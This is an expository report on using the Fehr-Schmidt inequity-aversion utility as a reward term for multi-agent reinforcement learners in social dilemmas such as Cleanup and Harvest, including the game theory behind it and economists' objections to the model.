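# Inequity aversion as a reward term in multi-agent reinforcement learning

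## Social dilemmas and agents that learn from reward

Inequity aversion is a dislike of differences between one's own pay-off and those of others. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt modelled it mathematically in 1999 by subtracting two penalties from a person's pay-off, one for having less than others and another for having more. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) applied the same two penalties to the rewards of artificial agents that learn by trial and error. They hoped that these agents would cooperate in social dilemmas, where each individual is tempted to act selfishly but the group is worse off if everyone does.

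### The Prisoner's Dilemma and its larger relatives

The smallest social dilemma has two players and one decision. Each player cooperates or defects without knowing what the other will do. With the conventional pay-offs, the ones in New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*, the game looks like this (the row player's pay-off comes first):

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
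| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four pay-offs are conventionally called the temptation (T = 5) for defecting against a cooperator, the reward (R = 3) for mutual cooperation, the punishment (P = 1) for mutual defection, and the sucker's pay-off (S = 0) for cooperating with a defector.

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so a player needs to know only its own pay-offs to choose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) sets out this argument in full. The argument also makes mutual defection the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. In every other outcome, at least one player is cooperating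 and would gain by defecting. So both players end up with 1 when both could have had 3.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, distinguish two reasons for defecting, greed and fear. Greed is present when T > R, so a player gains more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with one. Fear is present when P > S, so a player facing a defector does better by defecting too. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. Chicken (T = 4, R = 3, S = 1, P = 0) has only greed, because a player facing a defector does better by cooperating. Stag Hunt (R = 4, T = 3, P = 1, S = 0) has only fear, because nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator, but a player who doubts that the other will cooperate will defect to be safe.

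Dilemmas with more than two players come in two broad kinds. In a public goods dilemma, someone must make a personal sacrifice to provide something everybody shares, such as a clear irrigation canal. In a commons dilemma, the resource already exists and everyone must hold back from it, as with a fishery. Suppose five boats share a fishery, and each extra fish caught today is worth 1 to the boat that lands it but reduces the value of the future catch by 3, split evenly among the five boats. The boat that lands the fish gains 1 and loses only 0.6, so its crew has a reason to catch it. If all five crews each catch an extra fish, each boat gains 1 and loses 3.

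### Policies, returns and independent learners

A one-shot game treats cooperation as a single act, but keeping a canal clear takes a season of work, so Leibo and colleagues treat cooperation as a property of a whole course of behaviour. Their sequential social dilemmas run over many time steps. Some courses of behaviour count as cooperating and others as defecting, and their long-run pay-offs satisfy the same inequalities as in a matrix like the one above.

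The formal setting is a Markov game. At each time step the world is in some state, which includes details such as the positions of the agents and apples. Each agent observes the state, usually only part of it, and picks an action. The current state and all the agents' actions determine the probability of each possible next state, and each agent gets its own reward. Reward from the environment is called extrinsic, to distinguish it from any reward a designer adds.

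An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into probabilities of actions. In this literature the rule is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network so as to raise the agent's discounted return,

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_i^t\right],$$

where $r_i^t$ is agent $i$'s reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the default of Leibo and colleagues, an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now, and an apple 500 steps away less than 0.01.

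An independent learner trains its own policy on its own reward while the other agents do the same. It doesn't model the others as learners but treats them as part of the environment, which therefore changes as they learn. A patch of fruit that an agent could safely leave alone early in training may not be safe later, when other agents have learned to strip it.

Most of the agents in this field learn by an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second estimate, of the return an agent can expect from its present situation. After an action, the algorithm adds up the rewards of the next $k$ steps, adds the critic's estimate of what comes after them, and subtracts what the critic had expected at the start:

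$$A_t = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t).$$

This difference is called the advantage. The update makes the action more likely in that situation if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Anything a designer adds to the reward enters the sum, so a penalty for inequality can change behaviour. Hughes and colleagues used a version called A3C, with 24 copies of each agent playing in parallel. Later studies mostly use PPO (proximal policy optimization), from the same family.

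### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested their agents in two games, one for each kind of dilemma. Both games place five agents on a two-dimensional grid, and each agent sees a 15×15 window around itself. Agents can move, turn and fire beams. An agent receives a reward of 1 for eating an apple. It can also punish another agent with a fining beam. A hit gives the user a reward of −1 and the target −50, and a miss has no penalty. There is no other extrinsic reward.

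Cleanup is the public goods game. Apples grow in a field, and a river some distance away supplies the field with water. On each time step waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40% of the river. More waste means slower apple growth, and at 40% growth stops. Every episode starts with the river already that dirty, so nobody eats until somebody cleans. Agents clean with a second beam, which earns them nothing and keeps them away from the apples while they use it. (The paper's supplement gives the growth probability as 0.125x, with x the saturation of the river. Read literally, that would make a dirtier river grow more apples, so x presumably stands for how clean the river is.)

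Harvest is the commons game. There is nothing to clean. Whether an eaten apple grows back depends on how many apples remain within two steps of the empty cell:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the orchard resets. If two apples grow far from any others, an agent that eats one and leaves the other can expect a new apple about every 200 steps, or roughly five over the episode. An agent that eats both gets one extra apple immediately, but nothing regrows there until the reset. With five agents in the orchard, however, another may well eat the apple that one agent leaves.

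Other groups have since rebuilt both games with different maps, views and numbers of agents, so scores can be safely compared only within the same paper.

### Reading a Schelling diagram

A pay-off matrix becomes unwieldy with five players, so Hughes and colleagues use a Schelling diagram instead. The horizontal axis shows how many of the *other* players cooperate. One line shows what a player earns by cooperating, and another shows what it earns by defecting. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the diagram has two positions. When the other player defects, the cooperation line is at 0 and the defection line is at 1. When the other player cooperates, the lines are at 3 and 5. The number of cooperators tends to fall where the defection line is higher, because a cooperator gains by switching, and tends to rise where the cooperation line is higher.

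Write $C(\ell)$ and $D(\ell)$ for the two lines when $\ell$ of the others cooperate, in a game with $N$ players. The game is a social dilemma if

- $C(N-1) > D(0)$: everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting;
- $C(N-1) > C(0)$: cooperating in company beats cooperating alone;
- $D(\ell) > C(\ell)$ when few others cooperate (fear), or when many do (greed), or both.

Hughes and colleagues count all cooperators in one part of their definition and apparently only cooperators other than the agent itself in another. This report counts only the others throughout, to avoid the ambiguity. For what they call an intertemporal social dilemma, Hughes and colleagues also require that the policy with the highest reward over a short enough stretch of future steps be a defecting one. Cleanup and Harvest both meet this condition, since eating gives an immediate reward and the damage builds up slowly.

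Nobody can work out the two lines for a game like Harvest by hand, so researchers train cooperators and defectors and measure their rewards. In Harvest, Hughes and colleagues made cooperators by blocking some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they made free-riders by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the rest a small group reward to keep them cleaning. In *SocialJax* (2025), a faster re-implementation of these and other games, Guo, Shi and colleagues used agents trained on a common reward as cooperators and agents trained on individual rewards as defectors.

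Their diagrams show that agents are driven to defect by greed in Clean Up and by fear in the open version of Harvest. In Clean Up, apples grow only if at least three agents clean, and once enough others are cleaning, an agent gets more reward by staying in the field. In Harvest, when all the others hold back, an agent gets more reward by holding back too, but a single defector who takes the last apple from patch after patch severely harms everyone else. The diagrams describe the incentives among the particular policies used to make them. A cooperator that also fines defectors, for instance, would produce different lines.

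### Measuring how a group does

One agent's score is a poor measure of how a group is doing, since it may be high because the others are doing badly. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the commons game on which Harvest is based and proposed several group measures. Hughes and colleagues adopted three of them.

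Collective return is the total extrinsic reward of all agents in an episode, including fines (the formula in both papers also divides by the episode's length). A single hit with the fining beam lowers the total by 51, as much as the reward from 51 apples, so Hughes and colleagues plot the number of apples eaten in Harvest separately.

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, the economists' usual index of income inequality. With $R_i$ for agent $i$'s return over the episode,

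$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_i R_i}.$$

Five agents with equal returns score 1 on the equality index. If three eat 100 apples each and two clean the river for no reward, the score is 0.6. If one agent takes everything, the score is 0.2, the minimum for five agents when no return is negative. Heavy fines can push returns below zero, and the index is then no longer meaningful. The index also doesn't measure how large the returns are, so five agents with equally low returns still score 1.

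Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect positive rewards. A group that eats all the apples at a steady rate in the first 200 steps scores about 100, and a group that eats steadily through all 1,000 steps scores about 500. For Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues also count the waste cells that agents clear.

Some recent work adds Nash welfare, which combines production and balance in one number. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) computes it by adding 1 to each agent's return, taking the geometric mean and subtracting 1. For the three eaters and two cleaners above, it comes to about 15, although the average return is 60. Agents that get nothing pull Nash welfare down, even when the collective return is high.

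### Why independent learners fail

When an agent in Harvest eats the last apple of a patch, it adds 1 to its next reward, but all five agents lose the fruit that the patch would have borne over the following hundreds of steps. To learn restraint, the agent would have to connect a poor harvest at, say, step 700 with the apple it ate at step 200, even though it has acted many times since and the other four agents have been changing too. Working out which earlier action deserves the credit or blame for a later reward is called the temporal credit assignment problem. Hughes and colleagues name it as one of two obstacles to cooperation. The other is collective action, since restraint by one agent does little good if the others do not hold back.

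Experiments by Perolat and colleagues help show which of the two matters more. They first put a single learner on a small map, where it came close to the best possible sustainable policy, so delay alone did not prevent it from learning well. Groups of the same kind of learner did much worse. Apples stayed plentiful while the agents wandered more or less at random. After about 900 episodes, the agents had become skilled at finding fruit, and they began to destroy the stock in every episode. At the low point, they gathered less than half as many apples as they had when acting randomly.

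In that version of the game, the beam removes its target from play for 25 steps. The groups eventually recovered because, from about episode 1,500, the agents learned to shoot each other. This left fewer of them in the orchard at any moment, and the yield climbed back to slightly above its starting level. With the beam disabled, the learned policies were much less sustainable. Hughes and colleagues replaced removal with a fine, so a hit no longer reduces the number of competitors, and their plain A3C agents failed to find good outcomes in either game.

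Mohamed and colleagues describe a game with hardly any delay, Escape Room, in which five agents share a room with a lever and a door. If at least three pull the lever in the same step, each of them loses 1 and every agent standing at the door immediately earns 10. The benefit therefore always goes to agents who didn't pull. The group can earn at most 17 in an episode, but plain PPO agents never learn to pull the lever and earn 0. Together with the lone harvester, this suggests that spreading losses and benefits over other agents is enough to stop cooperation, and that delay makes cooperation even harder. The games and algorithms differ, though, and none of these studies varies the two factors separately in Harvest itself.

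In practice both factors are present and the failures are large. Guo and colleagues trained PPO agents on individual rewards and recorded returns of 0 in Clean Up and 67 in open Harvest, where agents trained on a common reward reached 420. The problem also appears in large language models. In *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), teams of five current language models, among them GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, played extended versions of the two games with hidden rules, carrying written notes from one trial to the next. Every team eventually exhausted the orchard, and in the cleaning game fewer and fewer agents did the work. The hidden rules make the task harder for reasons unrelated to selfishness, but the strongest model wrote about the dilemma in its notes and still fell into it.

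### Why not simply reward the group total?

If agents defect because the harm falls on others, a designer could remove the conflict of interest by giving every agent the group's total reward. But an agent then cannot tell whether its own action changed the total. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe the extreme result as the "lazy agent" problem. One agent learns something useful, and a second learns to do nothing because its exploration gets in the first one's way and lowers the team's reward. In their example, a two-player football team learns from goals scored, and the weaker player stops shooting because its shots usually turn out worse. The signal gets noisier with more agents, since less of the total depends on any one of them.

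In SocialJax, the common reward raised the return in Clean Up from 0 to 970. This later result does not support Hughes and colleagues' description of naive optimization of group reward as ineffective. But the return was higher, averaging 1,780, when another agent's apple counted half as much as an agent's own, which Guo and colleagues take as consistent with easier credit assignment.

There are other objections to a group reward. Agents trained on one may overfit to the partners they trained with, and the group's total reward may be private outside a simulation. A group reward also assumes away the question Hughes and colleagues set out to study, which is how cooperation arises among individuals with their own interests. Inequity aversion keeps those individual interests and adds a term to each agent's reward. The privacy objection still applies, though, because an agent cannot compare its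 earnings with its neighbours' unless it knows what they earn.

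## The Fehr-Schmidt utility function and its predictions

The added term comes from a model of human behaviour. By the late 1990s economists had experimental results that seemed to conflict. In two-person bargaining, people often refused money rather than accept a small share. In experimental markets almost everyone acted selfishly, even when one side took all the gains. Cooperation in group projects collapsed in some experiments and thrived in others. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Fehr and Schmidt argued that one simple utility function could explain all these results if some people are purely selfish and others also dislike inequality. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and economists assume that a player picks the action with the highest expected utility.

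### The formula

Suppose $N$ players end up with pay-offs $x_1, \dots, x_N$. Player $i$'s utility is

$$U_i(x) = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \max\{x_j - x_i, 0\} - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \max\{x_i - x_j, 0\},$$

with $0 \le \beta_i < 1$ and $\beta_i \le \alpha_i$.

The first term is the player's own pay-off. In the middle term, $\max\{x_j - x_i, 0\}$ is the amount by which player $j$ is ahead, or zero if $j$ is not ahead. The penalty for being behind is the sum of these gaps, divided by the number of other players and multiplied by $\alpha_i$. The last term does the same for the players whom $i$ is ahead of, with weight $\beta_i$. A selfish player has $\alpha_i = \beta_i = 0$.

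In the earlier example, three agents eat 100 apples each while two clean the river for no reward. Suppose every agent has α = 1 and β = 0.5. An eater is 100 ahead of each of the two cleaners, so its penalty is 0.5 × 200/4 = 25 and its utility is 75. A cleaner is 100 behind each of the three eaters, so its utility is 0 − 300/4 = −75.

Fehr and Schmidt divide by $N-1$ so that inequality weighs equally against a player's own pay-off in small and large groups. This also makes any one of the other players matter less as the group grows. The aversion is self-centred, so players compare themselves with each of the others but don't care about gaps among the others. If one eater handed 50 apples to another, a cleaner's utility would stay at −75.

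The formula requires a reference group and a standard of equality, and Fehr and Schmidt base both on laboratory experiments. Subjects arrive as strangers and get their roles at random, so it is reasonable to assume that they compare themselves with the other players and regard equal pay-offs as fair. Outside the laboratory, whom people compare themselves with is an empirical question. Subjects who know the rules of the game also don't need to see each other's earnings, because they can work out what each outcome would pay everyone. An independent learner doesn't know the rules, so hidden rewards are a more serious problem for artificial agents.

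### Limits on the two weights

The condition β < 1 rules out a player destroying its own payoff to reduce its lead. A player who is ahead of everyone and throws away one unit loses 1 and narrows every gap by 1, so its utility changes by −1 + β. With β = 1 it would be willing to throw away the unit just to reduce its lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find very implausible.

In a two-player game, giving the other player a dollar narrows the gap by 2, so a player who is ahead and has β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping the dollar and giving it away. In a larger group, a gift from the leader to one other player narrows that gap by 2 but each of the remaining gaps by only 1. The gift then raises the leader's utility only if β > (N−1)/N, which is 0.8 in a group of five. A player whose β is high enough to give in a pair may therefore keep the dollar in a larger group.

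The condition β ≥ 0 excludes people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe that such people exist but argue that they have virtually no effect on the outcomes of the experiments in question.

Fehr and Schmidt base the assumption that β ≤ α on a 1989 study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, who asked subjects to rank outcomes that differed in what they and another person received. The subjects strongly disliked having less than the other person. Many also disliked having more, but less strongly. Later studies have not always found this ordering in people, and the designer of an artificial agent does not have to follow it.

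α has no upper limit. A player who is behind will give up one dollar if this makes the player ahead lose at least (1+α)/α dollars. That minimum is 2 dollars when α = 1 and 1.25 dollars when α = 4.

The formula is also linear, so the exchange rate between money and equality never changes. This is probably too simple. The formula predicts that someone dividing a sum with a powerless recipient will give nothing if β is below 0.5 and exactly half if it is above. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that a fair number of subjects in such experiments behave as if their dislike of being ahead were not linear.

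### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share $s$ of a fixed sum, here set to 1. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps $1-s$. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer offers next to nothing.

Now give the responder the Fehr-Schmidt utility. Refusing yields 0. Accepting an offer below one half leaves the responder behind by $1-2s$ and yields $s - \alpha(1-2s)$. This is negative whenever

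$$s < \frac{\alpha}{1+2\alpha}.$$

A responder with α = 1/3 refuses any offer below one fifth of the total, and one with α = 1 refuses any offer below one third. The threshold rises with α but never reaches one half. A responder never refuses more than half, because with β < 1 the money is worth more to them than the discomfort of being ahead.

The proposer's offer depends on both players. With β above 0.5, the proposer offers half voluntarily. With β below 0.5, the proposer would rather keep everything but has to offer the responder's threshold to get a deal. A completely selfish proposer facing a responder with α = 1 therefore gives up a third of the money. If the proposer doesn't know the responder's α, it has to weigh the better chance of acceptance from a higher offer against keeping less money.

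The model's predictions fit ultimatum game experiments reasonably well. Fehr and Schmidt pooled 875 offers from studies in several countries, with stakes up to three months' income. About 71% of the offers were between 0.4 and 0.5 of the sum, and fewer than 4% were below 0.2. Offers above half were very rare, and responders often rejected low ones.

Simple altruism cannot produce these refusals. Collins points out in *Distribution*, a chapter of an online behavioural economics text, that a refusal lowers both players' pay-offs, so someone who puts a positive weight on each would never refuse. Refusing requires a negative weight on the pay-off of someone who is ahead, which α supplies.

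### Why competition can make fairness irrelevant

The same preferences can lead to extremely unequal outcomes. Suppose several proposers bid for one responder, who can accept or reject only the highest offer. Fehr and Schmidt prove that, whatever the players' weights, at least two proposers offer the entire sum and the responder accepts. If the highest bid were lower, a losing proposer could bid slightly more, earn something and end up ahead of the other proposers. Holding back would not prevent inequality, because another proposer would come out ahead anyway. When Roth and colleagues ran this game with nine proposers in four countries in 1991, play reached the predicted outcome after five or six rounds.

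Competition among responders has a similar effect. One proposer makes an offer, several responders decide at the same time whether to accept it, and a random draw picks one of those who accept. If one responder has α = 0, the proposer can offer nothing and that responder will still accept, so the others cannot block the deal by refusing. In the only experiment available to Fehr and Schmidt, 71% of responders were willing to accept zero by the fifth round, and the average offer had fallen to 15%.

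Fehr and Schmidt conclude that inequality aversion changes behaviour only if a single player can do something about the inequality. They illustrate this with a variant of the first market in which the winning proposer may cancel the deal. An envious winner might then destroy the whole surplus, so the responder has reason to prefer a modest offer that the winner is likely to honour. The conclusion also matters for commons dilemmas, because an agent that holds back alone in an orchard shared by five agents leaves the inequality in place and only changes its own position in it.

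### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, inequality arises only when one player cooperates and the other defects. The gap is then 5. If both players have the same weights, their utilities are:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | −5α, 5 − 5β |
| Row defects | 5 − 5β, −5α | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is a best reply to a cooperator if 3 ≥ 5 − 5β, so if β ≥ 0.4. For any Prisoner's Dilemma the condition is

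$$\beta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-S}.$$

Cooperating is never a best reply to a defector, because it yields −5α while defecting yields 1. When β is above 0.4, each player's best reply is therefore to match the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. The aversion to being ahead has removed greed as a reason to defect and turned the game into a Stag Hunt. Fear is still a reason to defect, and a larger α strengthens it.

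How confident must a player be before it cooperates? Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, works this out in an appendix on inequity aversion. If a player thinks that the other will cooperate with probability $q$, its expected gain from cooperating rather than defecting is

$$(T-S)\,[\,q\beta - (1-q)\alpha\,] - [\,q(T-R) + (1-q)(P-S)\,].$$

The second bracket is the material cost of cooperating. In the first bracket, β counts in favour of cooperation to the extent that the other player is likely to cooperate, and α counts against it to the extent that the other is likely to defect. Setting the gain to zero gives the lowest probability at which cooperation pays:

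| β | α | Lowest probability of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.69 |

The top row violates the condition β ≤ α. A player who satisfies it will cooperate in this game only if they think the other player's chance of cooperating is above two thirds, even with β close to 1. So when nobody can punish a defector, aversion to being behind makes cooperation harder.

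Most of Hashidate's paper concerns altruists, who add the other player's pay-off to their own with some weight. In the game above, an altruist with a weight of 0.7 cooperates whatever the other does, because the 5 that a defector gains counts as a benefit. For an inequity-averse player, that 5 lowers utility because it puts the defector further ahead.

Hashidate mainly studies players who don't know each other's preferences. In equilibrium, if everyone expects a share $q$ of players to cooperate, that share does. In one example, the pay-offs are T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −2, with α spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β between 0 and 3. This example has three equilibria, in which nobody cooperates, about 39% do, or about 86% do. The middle one is unstable. The same people, with the same knowledge of one another, could therefore cooperate or defect depending on what they expect.

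But the example lets β go up to 3, although the paper's own definition keeps it below 1. If β is spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead, only universal defection survives. In that game a player needs β of at least 0.25 to cooperate even when certain that the other will, so a quarter of the players always defect. Once the rest allow for this, only about 42% are still willing to cooperate, and a few more rounds of such reasoning leave nobody. The general point still holds for other populations. If everyone had a β of 0.25 or more, for instance, universal cooperation would confirm itself. (A corollary in the same appendix has players cooperating for certain at some weights where the formula above makes defection better whatever they believe. The formula follows directly from the pay-offs and is the safer guide.)

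Hashidate also considers players who distrust their own beliefs and guard against being wrong. These players act as if their opponents were less averse to being ahead, and more averse to being behind, than they think most likely. Either change makes an opponent more likely to defect, so enough doubt can end cooperation that an accurate belief would have supported.

### Public goods without punishment

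In the standard public goods game, each of $N$ players has the same endowment and decides how much of it to contribute. Every unit contributed pays $a$ to each player, where $1/N < a < 1$. A contributor thus loses $1-a$ on each unit, while the group as a whole gains. Since everyone receives the same amount from the common pot, the gap between two players' pay-offs equals the gap between their contributions.

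Fehr and Schmidt show that under certain conditions a single selfish player can reduce everyone's contributions to zero, even if the others care strongly about equality. The conditions follow from what a player gains by contributing one unit less.

Contributing one unit less raises a player's own payoff by $1-a$. At worst, it also puts the player one unit further ahead of everybody else, which lowers their utility by β. A player with $a + \beta < 1$ therefore contributes nothing, whatever the others do. With $a = 0.4$, this holds for any β below 0.6, so a player can free-ride in this game without being wholly selfish.

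Suppose now that $k$ players free-ride and the rest all contribute the same amount. A contributor who gives one unit less saves $1-a$ and also falls less far behind the $k$ free-riders, which is worth $\alpha k/(N-1)$. On the other side, it moves ahead of the remaining contributors, which costs $\beta(N-1-k)/(N-1)$. It keeps contributing only if

$$\frac{k}{N-1} \le \frac{a+\beta-1}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

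If every contributor meets this condition, positive contributions can be an equilibrium. Zero contributions also remain an equilibrium, because a lone contributor loses money and ends up with less than the others.

Because β ≤ α and β < 1, the right-hand side is always smaller than $a/2$. So if free-riders make up at least $a/2$ of a contributor's fellow players, nobody contributes, no matter how inequity-averse the rest are. In a group of five with $a = 0.4$, the critical share is 0.2, and one free-rider is enough to stop all contributions because he is a quarter of the other four players. In a group of 101 with the same $a$, 20 free-riders are needed.

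Aversion to being behind accounts for much of the breakdown in cooperation. Suppose there are five players with $a = 0.8$, one selfish and four with β = 0.5. If those four have α = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.3 and they can keep contributing. If they have α = 2, it is 0.12 and contributions collapse. The four care more about equality in the second case, but they can reach it only if nobody contributes.

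### Public goods with punishment

The result changes when a second stage lets each player, after seeing all the contributions, pay $c < 1$ to reduce another player's pay-off by 1. Selfish players never do this, since it only costs them money. Players who hate being behind may do it, and Fehr and Schmidt show that a few such players can give a selfish majority a reason to contribute.

Suppose $m$ players are potential enforcers, the rest are selfish, and everyone is contributing $g$. If one selfish player then contributes nothing, that player's payoff is $g$ higher than everyone else's. If each enforcer takes $g/(m-c)$ from the free-rider, the free-rider's payoff and the enforcers' payoffs become equal. The free-rider saves $(1-a)g$ by not contributing but loses more than $g$ to punishment, so contributing would have been better.

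The threat works only if the enforcers would carry it out. An enforcer who punishes slightly less saves money but leaves the free-rider ahead. Weighing the two gives the condition

$$c \le \frac{\alpha}{(N-1)(1+\alpha) - (m-1)(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

The enforcers must also have $a + \beta \ge 1$, or they would free-ride themselves. In a group of five, a single enforcer with α = 1 will punish if $c$ is at most 0.125, meaning that each unit the enforcer gives up takes at least 8 from the free-rider. For the fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest, $c$ is only 1/50, or 0.02, so a single player with quite a small α would be willing to punish. However, agents in those games must first learn to find and hit a free-rider, and they cannot adjust the size of the fine.

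Punishment makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The argument works for any contribution $g$ from zero to the whole endowment, so the group can also settle on contributing little.

Human groups behave roughly as the analysis suggests. As de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck recount in *Fairness in multi-agent systems* (2008), many subjects contribute at first and then give less and less when they cannot punish. When they can, contributions rise, even if the experimenters tell them they will never meet the same people again. A large α thus undermines cooperation when people can respond to a free-rider only by withholding their own contributions, and supports it when they can punish at low cost.

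### Objections from economists

The formula depends only on final pay-offs, but people also care about how those pay-offs came about. Responders in the ultimatum game are more likely to refuse a low offer if the proposer chose it freely than if a roll of the dice forced it. They also refuse an offer of 20% much less often when the proposer's only alternative was to give away 80%. De Jong and colleagues cite both findings, from work by Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher, as cases that inequity aversion cannot explain. Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter, but left them out because the leading model of intentions at the time, Matthew Rabin's, applied only to simple two-person games and required a much more difficult kind of game theory. This is a fair reason for an economist who wants to analyse markets and groups, but the omission carries over to artificial agents, whose penalty for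 being behind is the same whether a neighbour got ahead by stripping the orchard or by starting next to more apples.

People's idea of a fair share also depends on need. De Jong and colleagues asked students and staff in Maastricht to imagine dividing money with someone ten times richer or poorer than themselves. With 10 euros to divide, participants offered on average about 45% to someone equally wealthy and about 65% to someone poorer. No choice of α and β produces an offer above one half. Although the money was imaginary, answers to the ordinary version of the game resembled those from experiments with real stakes. To fit the answers, de Jong and colleagues rescaled each person's pay-off by a priority before applying the formula.

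A more basic disagreement is whether people want equality at all or would rather have a larger total. In 2002 Gary Charness and Rabin proposed a more general function. As Collins presents it, a player weights the other's pay-off by ρ when ahead and by σ when behind, and gives its own pay-off the remaining weight. This is the two-player Fehr-Schmidt function with β = ρ and α = −σ, except that σ may be positive, so a player can value gains to someone who already has more. A player who wants to maximize the total has ρ = σ = 0.5, or β = 0.5 and α = −0.5. So in a two-player game, the group reward discussed earlier differs from inequity aversion in the sign of α.

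In an example from Collins, a player with α = 0.5 chooses between getting 0 while the other gets 1, and getting 1 while the other gets 5. The utilities are −0.5 and −1, so the player chooses the first option, even though it gives both players less.

Charness and Rabin found that subjects were often more concerned with raising total welfare than with reducing differences. Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel reached a similar conclusion in 2004 from choices among three-person allocations, which the total pay-off and the pay-off of the worst-off person explained better than inequity aversion did. Fehr, Michael Naef and Schmidt replied that the preference for efficiency was strongest among students of economics and business, and that other people cared more about equality. If so, the disagreement is partly due to who takes part in the experiments, but the formula still does not describe everyone.

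The harshest criticism came from Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked, who in 2010 accused Fehr and Schmidt of fitting their theory selectively. Ordinary self-interest is the special case α = β = 0, so if the weights are chosen after seeing the data, the theory always fits at least as well as the standard one. Binmore and Shaked also objected that Fehr and Schmidt chose their 1999 distribution of weights without formally estimating it. Fehr and Schmidt published a reply in the same journal issue. In 1999 they had limited their freedom to choose weights by looking for one distribution that would fit bargaining, market and cooperation games together, and their result for competing proposers holds for any weights. Still, finding a distribution that fits several known results is weaker evidence than predicting a new result.

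Astrid Dannenberg and colleagues ran a better test in 2007. They first estimated each subject's weights from modified ultimatum games, then paired the subjects to play public goods games with and without punishment. According to de Jong and colleagues' summary, the weights explained some of the behavior, mostly in pairs where both subjects were strongly inequity-averse, and β seemed to matter more than α. These results modestly support the theory. How well it fits human behavior matters less to a designer of artificial agents, who sets the weights and can see what the agents then do.

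### Learning agents in one-shot bargaining

De Jong and colleagues were among the first to give this utility function to learning agents. Verbeeck, Tuyls and others had already used the general idea in 2007, but not the formula. They had agents that were doing well choose worse actions for a while so that others could catch up.

The later experiments used two bargaining games over a reward of 100. In a version of the ultimatum game extended to more than two agents, each agent in turn takes what it wants, and the last one gets what remains. In the Nash bargaining game, all agents state their demands at the same time, and everyone gets nothing if the demands add up to more than 100.

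Each learning agent kept a bell curve over possible demands. In every round it tried two of them, the mean of the curve and a random draw from it. The program worked out the pay-offs and converted them into Fehr-Schmidt utilities. If the random draw had done better than the mean, the agent moved its mean towards the draw. If it had done worse, the agent moved the mean away. Where the rules allowed rejection, if any agent's utility was negative, every agent got zero. The last agent in the ultimatum game did not learn and rejected any deal that gave it negative utility.

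All agents had α = 0.6 and, except in one set of runs, β = 0.3. They started from an equal split and played 10,000 rounds, and de Jong and colleagues repeated most experiments 1,000 times. Average pay-offs in the smaller games were:

| Game | Rejection possible? | β | Average pay-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum, 2 agents | no | 0.7 | 50.1 / 49.9 |
| Ultimatum, 2 agents | no | 0.3 | 100 / 0 |
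| Ultimatum, 2 agents | yes | 0.3 | 72.3 / 27.7 |
| Ultimatum, 3 agents | yes | 0.3 | 41 / 41 / 18 |
| Nash bargaining, 2 agents | either | 0.3 | 48.2 / 48.2 |

The two-agent ultimatum results match the theory closely. A proposer with β above 0.5 shared equally without any threat. One with β = 0.3 took everything when it could, and otherwise left the responder 27.7, close to the calculated threshold of 27.3. With three agents, the two learning agents split most of the reward evenly, and the fixed agent at the end got the least.

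The Nash bargaining result is weaker evidence. The agents would have accepted any division that gave each of them at least 27.3, and they started from an equal split, so their near-equal result may be due more to the starting point than to the utility function.

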